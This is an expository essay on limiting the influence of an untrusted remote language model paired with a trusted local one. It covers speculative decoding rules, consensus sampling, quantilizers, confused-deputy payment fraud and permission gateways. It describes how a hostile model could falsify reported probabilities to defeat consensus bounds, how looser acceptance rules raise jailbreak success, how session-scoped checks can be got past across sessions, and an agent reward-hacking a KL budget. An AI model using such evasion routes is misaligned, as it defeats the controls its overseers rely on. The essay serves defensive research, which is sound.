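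A looser rule accepts more of the draft and runs faster. One version adds a fixed tolerance to the acceptance probability. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) instead adjusts the tolerance to how uncertain the target is. With a fixed tolerance of 0.2, the system accepts a drafted "comply" with probability 1/6 + 0.2, or about 0.37, and the output complies with probability 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.22.

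| Where the token comes from | Exact rule: comply | Exact rule: refuse | Tolerance of 0.2: comply | Tolerance of 0.2: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted from the draft | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Redrawn after a rejection | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Output | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The tolerance lowers the rejection rate from 0.50 to 0.38 and moves 0.12 of the probability from refusing to complying. Yin and colleagues prove that no rule that tests a single draft can achieve a better trade-off. Lowering the minimum rejection rate by one percentage point moves the output at least one point away from the target.

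The form of the looser rule also matters. With a tolerance of 0.2, the system accepts a drafted token 20% of the time even if the target would never have written it. Leviathan and colleagues suggest a multiplicative rule instead, which caps each token's probability at, for example, twice the target's, so a token the target would never write stays impossible. But the cap applies to each token separately, so a ten-token phrase can be up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it would be under the target.

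### Reversing the roles

Usually, the small local model drafts tokens and the strong remote model is the target. The local model then affects how fast the text appears but not its content. If the remote model gives the wrong tax treatment 10% of the time, so does the pair, even if the local model wrote 80% of the tokens. The local model is the untrusted component in the security sense, and the guarantee protects the remote model's output from it.

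The firm could reverse the roles, so that the remote model drafts and the local model is the target. Under exact acceptance, the output would then follow the local model's own distribution. The remote model could not make the text better or worse, however capable or hostile it was, so the firm would be paying for drafts that don't improve on what its workstation could write alone. These conclusions are derived from the theorem, not from experiments.

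Suppose the right word for the staircase is "taxable", and the remote model gives it a probability of 0.9 while the local model gives it 0.3. Exact acceptance produces "taxable" with probability 0.3, so the remote model's knowledge of tax law does not improve the result. With a tolerance of 0.2, the probability rises to 0.9 × (0.3/0.9 + 0.2) = 0.48.

On another question, the remote model might give a probability of 0.9 to a wrong word that the local model gives 0.3. The same tolerance raises that word's probability to 0.48 too. The acceptance rule uses only the two probabilities, which are the same in both cases, so it can't accept the remote model's knowledge while rejecting its mistakes. Any gain in ability therefore requires looser acceptance, which gives up the exact guarantee. The firm had hoped not to rely on the remote model's reliability, but whether it gains or loses now depends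 on that.

The argument covers only drafting. If the local model reads the remote model's advice before it writes, the advice changes the local model's probabilities, and exact acceptance would then reproduce those changed probabilities, whether the advice is good or bad. The argument also does not apply to a gate such as the one in Certificate-Gated Prefix Acceptance, which tests what an action would do and can therefore accept a better plan than the trusted side would have found.

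*LoopSpec* (2026) restates the theorem for any valid proposal distribution. The proof assumes that the draft model drew each token from the probabilities it reports, which the firm can't take for granted when the draft model is remote. If the remote model always proposed "exempt" but reported a probability of 0.3, a local target that also gave "exempt" 0.3 would accept it every time. The firm can prevent this by having its own software draw each token from the reported probabilities. This slows the exchange, because the remote model must receive each drawn token before it can compute probabilities for the next.

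### A harmful draft model under strict acceptance

The theorem holds for ideal arithmetic, but a real system could have bugs or shortcuts that let the draft model influence the text. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested for such influence using a draft model trained to be harmful. At temperature zero, a model always writes its most probable token, so strict acceptance keeps a drafted token only if the target model would have written the same one.

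Kadadekar trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on human preference data with the labels reversed, so that it learned to prefer the harmful answers. On its own, it refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original model. Kadadekar then used it as the draft model for an unmodified three-billion-parameter Llama model.

All 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those the target produced with the ordinary draft model. The pair refused 79% of the harmful requests in one set, the same share as the target alone. Some samples used a looser rule called typical acceptance, but at temperature zero it is nearly the same test as strict acceptance.

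Kadadekar presents this as a check that the software does what the theorem predicts. By the same theorem, the reversed arrangement gains nothing, because even a very capable draft model would have left the output unchanged.

In practice, speculative decoding is exact only up to rounding error. In a separate comparison, Kadadekar ran targets with and without a draft model, and only 2,592 of 2,859 pairs of outputs (90.7%) were identical. The two ways of running the target add numbers in a different order, so they round differently, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Chen and colleagues likewise promise the target's distribution only "within hardware numerics". Of the 267 pairs that differed, 10 also differed in safety classification. The effect is small, and Kadadekar found no sign that it favours harmful answers.

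The matched comparisons all used targets of three billion parameters or fewer, one software package and single-turn prompts. They also leave open what happens above temperature zero, where Kadadekar considers the risk of leakage greatest. The proof covers that case, but a bug in the redrawing step might show up only there.

### What loose acceptance costs

Developers often prefer looser rules because they are faster, and they usually check that the answers remain about as useful. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checked safety. It tested six loose methods on two pairs of models: a Qwen with 0.6 billion parameters drafting for a Qwen with eight billion, and a Llama with one billion drafting for a Llama with eight billion.

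These tests also ran at temperature zero, but the six rules are still lenient at that setting. One, for example, accepts the target's second choice when it scores nearly as high as the first.

Two of the benchmarks measure how often the models resist jailbreaks, which try to make a model drop its safety rules, and prompt injections, which try to make it follow an outsider's instructions instead of the user's. The other two measure usefulness with programming problems (HumanEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table shows the percentage of the target's advantage over the draft model that each system kept. A score of 0% means the pair did no better than the draft model, and 100% means it did as well as the target. The figures for loose acceptance are averages over all six methods and a range of settings from cautious to aggressive.

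| Benchmark | Qwen, exact | Qwen, loose | Llama, exact | Llama, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 101.9% | 78.2% | 90.9% | 68.2% |
| Prompt injection | 91.5% | 70.0% | 98.3% | 75.5% |
| Programming | 94.7% | 87.4% | 93.3% | 81.4% |
| Mathematics | 100.0% | 93.2% | 97.6% | 91.5% |

Exact acceptance should score 100% on every benchmark. Rounding probably explains much of the shortfall, and with about 200 items per benchmark, a few changed answers are enough to move a score. It is therefore fairer to compare loose acceptance with the measured scores for exact acceptance than with 100%. Loose acceptance scored 22 to 24 points lower than exact acceptance on the two security benchmarks and 6 to 12 points lower on the two usefulness benchmarks.

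On its own, the Qwen target complied with 10.5% of the jailbreaks and solved 93% of the mathematics problems. The averages in the table imply that with loose acceptance, the pair complied with about 26% and solved about 90%. A developer who tested only the mathematics would see a small loss and might not notice that attacks succeeded more than twice as often.

With the Qwen pair, the most careful method kept 99.3% of the target's resistance to jailbreaks, and the least careful kept 56.6%. For several methods, resistance to attacks began to fall when the system accepted about 30% of drafted tokens, while usefulness did not start to fall until about 70%.

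Loose acceptance also often added little useful speed. On the programming and mathematics tests, exact acceptance ran 1.65 to 1.85 times as fast as the target model alone, and loose acceptance raised that factor by at most 0.12. The larger gains came on the attacks, where the two models disagree most and a user has the least reason to want the draft model's tokens.

All of these experiments paired a small draft model with a larger target model that resisted attacks much better. If the firm reversed the roles, a loose rule would accept tokens from the stronger model, which might well refuse more reliably than the local one. The losses in the table could then shrink or even become gains, but only if the remote model is benign.

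### Why the first tokens matter most

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference between safety and usefulness with a bound on how far a benchmark score can move:

change in score ≤ sum over all positions of (deviation at that position × sensitivity at that position)

The deviation is how much probability the loose rule moves away from the target's choices. The sensitivity is how much the final score can depend on which token comes next. In the fake certificate example, the first token has a deviation of 0.12. If that token alone decides whether the assistant complies, its sensitivity is 1, and the compliance rate can rise by 12 percentage points. The same deviation at the fiftieth token, with a sensitivity of 0.05, could change the rate by at most 0.6 percentage points.

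To estimate sensitivity, Zhang and colleagues tried several likely tokens at a given position, let the target finish the answer several times from each, and compared the average scores. On the attacks, sensitivity was concentrated in the first few tokens, because an answer that starts by refusing or agreeing usually continues that way. On programming and mathematics, it was spread more evenly, because a mistake in any line can spoil the solution. The loose rules also deviated most at the start of an answer, so on the attacks sensitivity and deviation were both largest there.

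This suggests a fix with little overhead. Zhang and colleagues' method, SecureSD, applies the exact rule to the first few tokens and the loose rule to the rest. Their results imply the following averages, on the same scale as before.

| Tokens under the exact rule | Qwen, jailbreaks | Qwen, prompt injection | Llama, jailbreaks | Llama, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 70.0% | 68.2% | 75.5% |
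| First 1 | 105.2% | 81.4% | 72.4% | 85.4% |
| First 4 | 106.4% | 91.3% | 100.3% | 89.5% |
| First 8 | 106.7% | 92.4% | 100.7% | 89.0% |

For the Qwen pair, strictly checking one token restored all the lost resistance to jailbreaks. The Llama pair needed four, because its loose rules deviated for longer. Strictly checking four tokens hardly affected speed, and scores on programming and mathematics stayed about the same or rose slightly. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the attacks to the method, applying the exact rule to the first 12 tokens still recovered most of the lost resistance.

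Tests support SecureSD's fix, but its guarantee covers only the tokens before the loose rule begins. It works because refusals happen to depend on the opening words. Strict checking of the first four tokens would not protect the firm's tax answer, which may depend on the word "exempt" in the third sentence, or a payment letter, which may depend on an account number in the last line.

### Giving a small model real influence

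Exact acceptance gives one model all the influence over the text. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, describe a way to share it. They train a small draft model to be unusually persistent in refusing harmful requests, and let it change the distribution that the output follows. The system scores each candidate token by

large model's probability + α × (small model's probability − large model's probability)

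The combined distribution is the large model's when α = 0 and the small model's when α = 1. Suppose the large model would comply with a harmful request with probability 0.6 and the small one with probability 0.1. The combination then complies with probability 0.45 at α = 0.3 and 0.2 at α = 0.8.

A fixed α didn't work well, because a high value made the large model less capable and a low one left it unsafe. The system therefore tracks how many of the small model's drafted tokens are accepted. When most are, it treats the request as ordinary, uses α = 0.3 for the Llama models, and mainly considers tokens that both models rank highly. When few are, it treats the disagreement as a sign of an attack, raises α to 0.8, and considers the top choices of either model, so that a refusal can be chosen even if the large model ranked it low.

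Wang and colleagues paired a 1.1-billion-parameter draft model with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The success rate of one set of attacks fell from 32.4% to 5.5%, and the pair took 29% less time per token than the large model alone. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the system refused 20.8% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, up only from 20.0%.

The larger model's mathematics score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%, because the small model is poor at mathematics and its preferences affect those answers too. A safety method can also make a system less useful by making it refuse too much. *SafeSpec* (2026), a later method for safer speculative decoding, let 5% of attacks through on average and wrongly refused 11% of harmless requests. A variant that simply refused let only 1% of attacks through but wrongly refused 67% of harmless requests.

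Even a weak model can be cautious, and it can evidently pass that caution on this way. But the combined text no longer follows either model's distribution, so the exact guarantee is lost and the evidence for safety consists of tests. The method also needs both models' probabilities at every token and a shared vocabulary, so the firm could not use it with a remote service that returns only text. It would have to run the strong model on its own server, and then it would no longer need to call another company's model.

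## Keeping results close to what the trusted model would do

Exact acceptance gives the remote model no influence over the text, so it can neither do harm nor help. A firm that wants some of the remote model's ability can instead allow it some influence and limit the chance of a harmful result to a multiple of the local model's own chance of producing one. This limit is only useful if the local model rarely does harm, so the firm has to trust it in that respect, even if it is bad at the task.

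### Choosing among the local model's drafts

Suppose the local model writes 100 possible repairs to the firm's invoice script. The remote model reads them and returns a number from 1 to 100, and the firm's own software installs the repair with that number.

A harmful repair can get through only if at least one draft is harmful. If each of N drafts is harmful with probability p, then

chance of a harmful result ≤ chance that at least one draft is harmful ≤ N × p

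The proof holds however the remote model chooses, even if the drafts aren't independent. If one draft in 10,000 would change the bank account number on the invoices, choosing among 100 drafts raises the risk to at most 1%.

Suppose each draft has a 1% chance of fixing the double discount. If the 100 drafts are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A remote model that recognises a working repair can raise the success rate from 1% to 63%. A hostile one can pick a useless draft every time, because the bound limits harm but doesn't guarantee that the chosen draft works.

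The remote model may be able to produce the right repair immediately, but this doesn't help unless the local model writes that repair in one of its drafts. Harder tasks need more drafts, and each extra draft loosens the bound. The table assumes the same harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Chance that one draft solves the task | Drafts needed for a 63% chance of a solution | Limit on the risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
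| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% (no protection) |

Selection therefore helps only when the local model solves the task much more often than it does harm. The remote model must also return only the number. If the local model writes new drafts after reading the remote model's comments, the harm rate of 1 in 10,000 no longer applies, because that rate is for a local model working without comments.

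Researchers call this method best-of-N, where N is the number of drafts, and the judge is usually a learned scoring model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a large N can make the answers worse. With more drafts, the judge is more likely to overrate a bad one and choose it, a failure known as reward hacking. Their alternative avoids this by treating uncertain scores pessimistically. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes another variant that provably eliminates reward hacking, but notes that it may be too conservative in practice. The bound on harm holds for any judge, but a firm with an unreliable judge may get better answers from fewer drafts.

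### Quantilizers

Choosing among N drafts makes any output at most N times as likely as it would be with a single draft. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied this kind of limit in general. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal, the quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those the local model might take, ranks the actions by how useful they seem, and draws one at random from the top fraction q.

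The top share has probability q under the base distribution, so drawing only from it multiplies the probability of each action there by 1/q and reduces all others to zero. The expected damage is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If the local model's repairs cause €2 of damage on average, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% causes at most €200 on average. The bound holds for any kind of damage, including kinds nobody has thought of. It also holds if an untrusted remote model ranks the actions, because the proof doesn't depend on the ranking.

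Best-of-N satisfies the same limit with N in place of 1/q, but it isn't quite a quantilizer, because the best of 100 independent drafts falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time. Taylor showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that obey this limit.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is probably fine even if nobody has inspected the apples, whereas searching hard for the "best" apple might turn up the rotten one. The comparison depends on most of the apples being good, and the paper raises the question of where such trusted distributions are supposed to come from.

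The limit can also be too loose when ordinary actions have large effects in both directions. Suppose the local model's purchasing decisions lose €1,000 and gain €1,010 on average. Drawing from the top 1% could raise the average loss to €100,000, with no guarantee that the gains would also rise. MIRI lists this weakness along with poor behaviour in repeated games.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting how hard a system optimises is probably not worth the large loss in performance, because it restricts all of the system's planning. This objection is weaker for a firm that can apply the limit only to selected tasks and use the remote model's full ability on the rest.

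### Short menus and long tasks

The firm can also write the options itself. For a late delivery, the firm could let the remote model choose between a refund, a discount and a new date. If all three are acceptable, the result will be too, and this guarantee doesn't depend on any probabilities.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) analyses this design for oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. The paper assumes the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that some possible message would persuade people to release it. Its low-bandwidth oracle can't send that message because it must choose from a list of answers that the designers consider safe. The paper also warns against questions whose answers can be self-fulfilling. For example, if the remote model names the customer most likely to leave and the firm then neglects that customer, the customer may leave for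 that reason alone.

A menu can hold hints instead of answers. If the invoice script has 100 lines, the remote model could return the number of the faulty line, and the local model would then write the repair. Suppose the local model's chance of writing a harmful repair, averaged over all 100 possible hints, is 1 in 10,000. The chances for all the hints then add up to 1%, so even the worst hint can't raise the chance above 1%, or 100 times the average. Choosing among 100 drafts has the same limit, but the right line number could make success far more likely than relying on one of 100 drafts to be correct.

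Choices that are safe one at a time may be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a designer who considers any 5-bit message safe but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles that supply 5 bits each could together send any of 1,024 messages, one of which may be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend splitting a question only if somebody can verify each part of the answer before asking for the next.

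Suppose the assistant asks the remote model on each of ten days whether to order a batch of oak or wait. Either choice is reasonable on any one day, and the local model alone would pick each half the time. Ten orders in a row would fill the workshop and empty the account. The local model alone would do this with probability 1 in 1,024, but the remote model can make it certain while at most doubling the chance of an order on any one day. The daily limits multiply to allow a 1,024-fold increase over ten days, just as the per-token caps multiplied in speculative decoding.

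The firm would do better to have the local model draft 100 complete ten-day plans and let the remote model pick one. The chance of ten orders in a row is then at most 100 in 1,024, or about 10%. A gate that checks total spending, like the one for the weekly payment limit, could prevent such a run.

Unrelated harms also accumulate. With a 1% limit on each consultation and one consultation on each of 250 working days, the firm could expect up to 2.5 harmful results a year.

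### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method for a firm that may have several models and not know which of them is safe. The method addresses harms that nobody can find by inspection, such as a secret message hidden in an image. It releases an answer only if several models could plausibly have written it.

The method uses k models, of which at least s should be safe, and runs for at most R rounds.

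1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write a complete answer.
2. Ask every model how likely it would have been to write exactly that answer.
3. Accept the answer with probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities divided by the average of all k.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

For one trusted local model and one untrusted remote model, k is 2 and s is 1. In each round, the chance that a given answer is both proposed and accepted is

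(local + remote)/2 × min(local, remote) / ((local + remote)/2) = min(local, remote)

where "local" and "remote" are the probabilities that the two models give the answer. The result is never more than the local model's own probability. Over R rounds, the chance of a harmful answer is therefore at most R times the local model's chance, whatever text the remote model writes. With a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and five rounds, the limit is 0.05%.

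The chance that a round produces an answer is called the overlap. It is the sum of min(local, remote) over all possible answers, where local and remote are the probabilities that the two models give each answer. Exact acceptance in speculative decoding has the same overlap but draws a replacement from the target model after a rejection, whereas consensus sampling tries again and may abstain. With an overlap of 0.2, consensus sampling abstains after five rounds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A hostile remote model can make it abstain every time by writing only answers that the local model never would, so the firm still needs a fallback.

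Kalai and colleagues also prove that the results are the same as if the safe models had written R drafts and some procedure had picked one of them or none. For the firm's pair, choosing among five local drafts could therefore achieve anything that five rounds of consensus sampling can. A firm that knows which model it trusts can use plain selection, which doesn't need probabilities.

The method is more useful with three models when any one of them may be hostile. If the two safe models have an overlap of 0.2, the method abstains at most 59% of the time after five rounds and 35% after ten, and the hostile model can't raise these limits.

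In a small test, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one of those pictures, and with four rounds it no longer abstained. The hostile source was easy to catch because it assigned its own picture a probability of 1.

Text is harder because two good models rarely write the same long answer. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to end every answer with a joke but to begin with different words from each other. Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests. Short answers overlap more, at least when the questions are easy. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), all four models agreed on 93.5% of school mathematics problems but on only 33.3% of those from a mathematics competition. A firm is most likely to ask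 for help with hard questions, where agreement is rarest.

One remedy is to seek consensus on each token instead of the whole answer. Narang and colleagues took the lower of the two models' probabilities for every possible next token and rescaled the results so they added up to 1. The combined model ended 305 of 320 answers with a joke and never used either opening word.

However, the rescaling removes the protection against a hostile model. Suppose the remote model puts all its probability on a harmful token to which the local model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. Under the formula, the lower of the two models' probabilities is then zero for every other token, so rescaling raises the harmful token's probability to 100%. Narang and colleagues designed the method for models trained on data from different suppliers, and they did not test it against suppliers who adapt to the rule.

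Kalai and colleagues list further limits. If all the models are unsafe on a question, the result will be too. The bound covers one question at a time, so the risk grows with repeated use. The bound also doesn't cover harms that arise only from several interactions together. They suggest ways to increase overlap, including having large models give short hints to a small model that is unlikely to plant hidden harm.

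### A variant that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which returns an answer instead of abstaining when all R rounds fail. It stores the rejected answers during the rounds, then takes those that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the most support from the models that rate it highest.

The risk is then at most R times the average risk of the safe models, plus the chance of reaching the final choice multiplied by the chance that this choice is harmful. With an overlap of 0.2 and five rounds, the added term could be as high as 33%. The argument that this term becomes negligible requires more safe models than unsafe ones, and the paper gives no theoretical guarantee of safety when the numbers are equal, as they are for the firm's pair.

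Suppose a malicious remote model always writes the same harmful text, which the local model would write with probability 0.01%. Consensus sampling would accept that text only 0.02% of the time. But the remote model gives every other text a probability of zero, so the harmful text still comes closest to acceptance. The variant returns it whenever the remote model wrote at least one of the five candidates, which happens 97% of the time.

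*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports better experimental results for the new variant, but it counts abstentions as failures. The results are more mixed when abstentions are counted separately from answers by unsafe models.

| Setting | Original: from safe models | Original: no answer | Original: from unsafe models | Variant: from safe models | Variant: from unsafe models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
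| Unsafe models in the minority | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| As many unsafe as safe models | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.4% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The variant answers every request, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. But in all three settings, it returns an unsafe model's answer for a larger share of requests. If the firm can wait for its accountant, an abstention does little harm and the original method is safer. The variant makes more sense when failing to answer is dangerous.

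### False reports of probability

Consensus sampling requires the probability that each model would write a given answer. For a remote model, that probability comes from the party the firm doesn't trust. Kalai and colleagues assume it is correct. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, applies their rule when the probabilities reported for the remote model are false.

Suppose again that the remote model always writes one harmful text, to which the local model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. An honest report would give the text a probability of 1, but the dishonest remote model reports 1 in 10,000, so the two models seem to agree perfectly. It also reports a probability of zero for everything else the local model writes, so the system rejects those drafts.

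| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model's stated probability for the harmful text | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Chance of accepting the text when the remote model writes it | 0.02% | 100% |
| Chance of a harmful result in one round | 0.01% | 50% |
| Chance of a harmful result within five rounds | 0.05% | 97% |

The bound allowed at most 0.05%. It fails because the local side can't tell from a single text how likely the remote model was to write it. Even honest providers may return only part of this information. When Narang and colleagues tried their token-by-token rule on two commercial models, they received only short lists of the most likely tokens. Taking the lower probability often led to abstention because the lists had no token in common.

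The firm can avoid the problem by letting only the local model write drafts. False numbers could then affect which draft the system accepts, but the result would still be one of R local drafts, so the risk would be at most R times the local model's.

### Unfamiliar situations

Capping the risk at a multiple of the local model's own risk is reassuring only if the local model's risk is small. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, the firm would need to test about 30,000 drafts and find none harmful. Even that would be weak evidence about situations unlike the ones it tested. If the local model's risk in a new situation is 1 in 100, choosing among 100 drafts guarantees no protection, because the cap is 100 times that risk, or 100%.

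Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this problem is fundamental when the trusted model predicts what trusted people would do. They consider an agent that seeks reward but must stay close to this predictor. They measure closeness by KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability the agent gives its own behaviour and the probability the predictor gives it. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

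Their main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and favours simple ones. For each explanation, there is a second one that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts that people will do whatever maximises the agent's reward. The second explanation needs only a slightly longer program, so the predictor gives it some weight. Observations before the event can't reduce that weight relative to the first explanation's, because both make the same predictions until then. When the event happens, the agent can switch to maximising reward while adding little KL divergence, even if people would never have behaved that way.

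More training data hardly helps, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and received a reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and the scoring model rated an empty reply as neutral. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used little more, because Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence. A language model acting as judge preferred the original Mixtral teacher to this agent in 88.7% of comparisons.

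These budgets allow much larger changes than choosing among 100 drafts, which uses at most 4.6 nats. The standard formula, log(n) − (n − 1)/n, gives 3.6 nats, although *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that it can be far from the true value. A KL budget is also a weaker limit than a fixed number of drafts, because it restricts only an average. An agent with a budget of 3.6 nats could raise the probability of a harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 47%, whereas choosing among 100 drafts can raise it to at most 1%.

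Selection therefore avoids part of the objection, but its safety still depends on how risky the local model is in the new situation. The remote model can make harm at most 100 times as likely as it would be with the local model alone, which may not be enough protection if the local model is dangerous there.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem describes an unrealistic algorithm and that today's systems are too weak to test it directly. The experiment supports only part of their argument, that an agent can exploit a predictor's tendency to continue simple patterns. In the theory, the agent's policy is simple because it maximises reward, but the silent policy in the experiment was simple for a different reason.

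They also propose a remedy, a pessimistic predictor that keeps every explanation that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, it gets 0, and an agent with any finite KL budget can't take it. When the explanations disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the predictor keeps the true explanation, staying close to the predictor is at least as strict as staying close to the trusted people. Earlier work by Cohen and others shows that the requests for help become rarer over time.

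Nobody yet knows how to compute such a predictor efficiently. The firm could approximate it with several local models and reject any draft to which at least one of them assigns a very low probability. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant explanations.

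## Keeping authority with the local side

The firm can also limit what its assistant is able to do, whatever either model writes.

Authority is permission to cause effects, such as paying a bill, sending mail from the firm's address or changing the invoice script. Influence is the ability to change what the holder of that permission does. A remote adviser without tools has no authority, but it has a lot of influence if the local model usually follows its advice.

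### The confused deputy

Suppose a thief writes to the firm in the name of its timber supplier.

1. The forged letter announces a new bank account. The assistant reads it while dealing with an overdue invoice for €2,400.
2. The assistant isn't sure what to do and consults the adviser, which receives the letter with the rest of the transcript.
3. The adviser recommends paying the new account today to avoid a late fee.
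4. The local model issues the payment, and the bank receives a valid instruction from the firm.

Neither the thief nor the adviser had access to the firm's bank account. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes such cases using the computer security term "confused deputy", which means a program that a less privileged program tricks into misusing its authority. Here the deputy is the local model. The letter may have misled the adviser, or the adviser may be hostile and have invented the new account. Either way, the local model sends the bank the same instruction, so taking away the adviser's tools doesn't prevent the payment.

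The firm's gate would block it, as long as nothing the adviser writes can add an account to the approved list. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) makes this a general rule by treating everything that models read or write as "data, never as authorization". The local model may use advice to decide what to propose, but whether the proposal takes effect depends only on records that ordinary software keeps outside the models. If the advice says "The owner has approved this payment", the gate ignores it and checks for a single-use approval token. Each token is tied to one exact action, so a token for paying €2,400 to the old account doesn't work for the new one.

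Telling the local model to "always ask before paying" doesn't enforce the rule, because the model can fail to follow it or someone can persuade the model to break it.

### Permissions that shrink at each handover

Muruaga's system applies the rule to assistants that pass work on to other agents. Its trusted components are the service that identifies people and agents, the signed rules and the software that evaluates them, the gateway that every tool call must go through, the approval service, and a log that nobody can rewrite. The design allows for any of the models being compromised.

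Each agent has a scope, which lists the files, actions and classes of data it may use and the combinations of actions it may not take. When one agent hands work to another, the gateway calculates the new agent's scope. The new agent may do only what both the first agent's scope and the rules for the new job permit, and it inherits the prohibitions from both. For example, if the firm's assistant gives a sub-agent the job of sending payment reminders, the sub-agent may use a file only if both the assistant's scope and the rules for sending reminders permit it.

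| | Assistant's scope | Rules for the reminder job | Sub-agent's scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Invoices, mail, payroll | Invoices, mail, bank statements | Invoices, mail |
| Actions | Read, send, delete, pay | Read, send, delete | Read, send, delete |
| Forbidden combinations | Pay and delete | Send and delete | Both |

Since permissions can only shrink and prohibitions can only accumulate, an agent never has more authority than the agent that delegated to it, however long the chain. Spending also carries over, so if the assistant has spent €3,000 of its €5,000 budget, the sub-agent starts with that €3,000 already counted against it. The theorem covers only a single chain. If the assistant creates two sub-agents at once, both must draw on one shared total, or each could spend the same remaining €2,000.

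The forbidden combinations are meant to prevent harm that requires more than one permission. The assistant may need to read confidential files and to send mail outside the firm, but with both permissions it could leak the payroll. The gateway therefore records which types of action have occurred in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. It can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a confidential file, copying it into an ordinary one and sending the copy.

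Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can then produce a forbidden outcome, given three assumptions. For every such outcome, the list must include a pair of actions that the outcome requires. The gateway must decide on one action at a time, and the list must stay fixed during the session. The first assumption is the most fragile. The complete list stopped all 544 data-theft attacks in tests, but 39.9% succeeded when a single pair was missing.

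A second test simulated a model entirely under an attacker's control by inserting the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one. Attacks that sent data or money out succeeded 75 to 100% of the time without the defence, depending on the type of task, and never succeeded with it. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. The defence also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person was available to approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody was.

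The record of past actions covers only one session. Muruaga's own tests confirmed that an assistant can get past the check by reading the payroll in one session and sending it out in the next. Long sessions would close this gap but make the assistant hard to use, because reading the payroll once would block outgoing mail until the session ended. The owner can permit a combination of actions for a declared task, such as sending the monthly payroll to the accountant, but only before the session starts.

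### A proof that covers any model

*Bounded Agents* proves that its rules are sound, but a bug in the gateway could still let a forbidden action through. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) checks the software that carries out the model's actions.

1. Define a fixed list of action types that the model can request.
2. Represent the model as a procedure that may return any action on the list at any time. The proof then has to cover every possible model, including a hostile one.
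3. Write a simple abstract version of the software and prove that it obeys the policy for every sequence of actions.
4. Prove that each step of the detailed version matches a step of the abstract one, so that the policy holds there too.

The Dafny verifier checks both proofs and compiles the result to Python. Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. The verified software reads only files inside a chosen folder, calls only approved tools, and stops after a set number of steps.

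The guarantee assumes nothing about the model's training, intentions or ability, but it does rely on the following.

- The policy forbids everything that the firm wants to forbid.
- Every effect on the outside world goes through the verified software, and the events in the proof correspond to real effects.
- Dafny's verifier and compiler work correctly, as does the small piece of code that turns the model's text into a typed action.
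- Python, the operating system and the hardware behave as expected. The proof is about a formal model of the software and leaves out timing and simultaneous operations.

The policy can fail in a way the proof doesn't reveal. Language models wrote the formal specifications, and in one test the template had no field for the program's most important effects. A model that could see the code left the nearest field empty, so any program would satisfy the rule about that field. The specification still passed every automatic check, much like the verified programs without postconditions.

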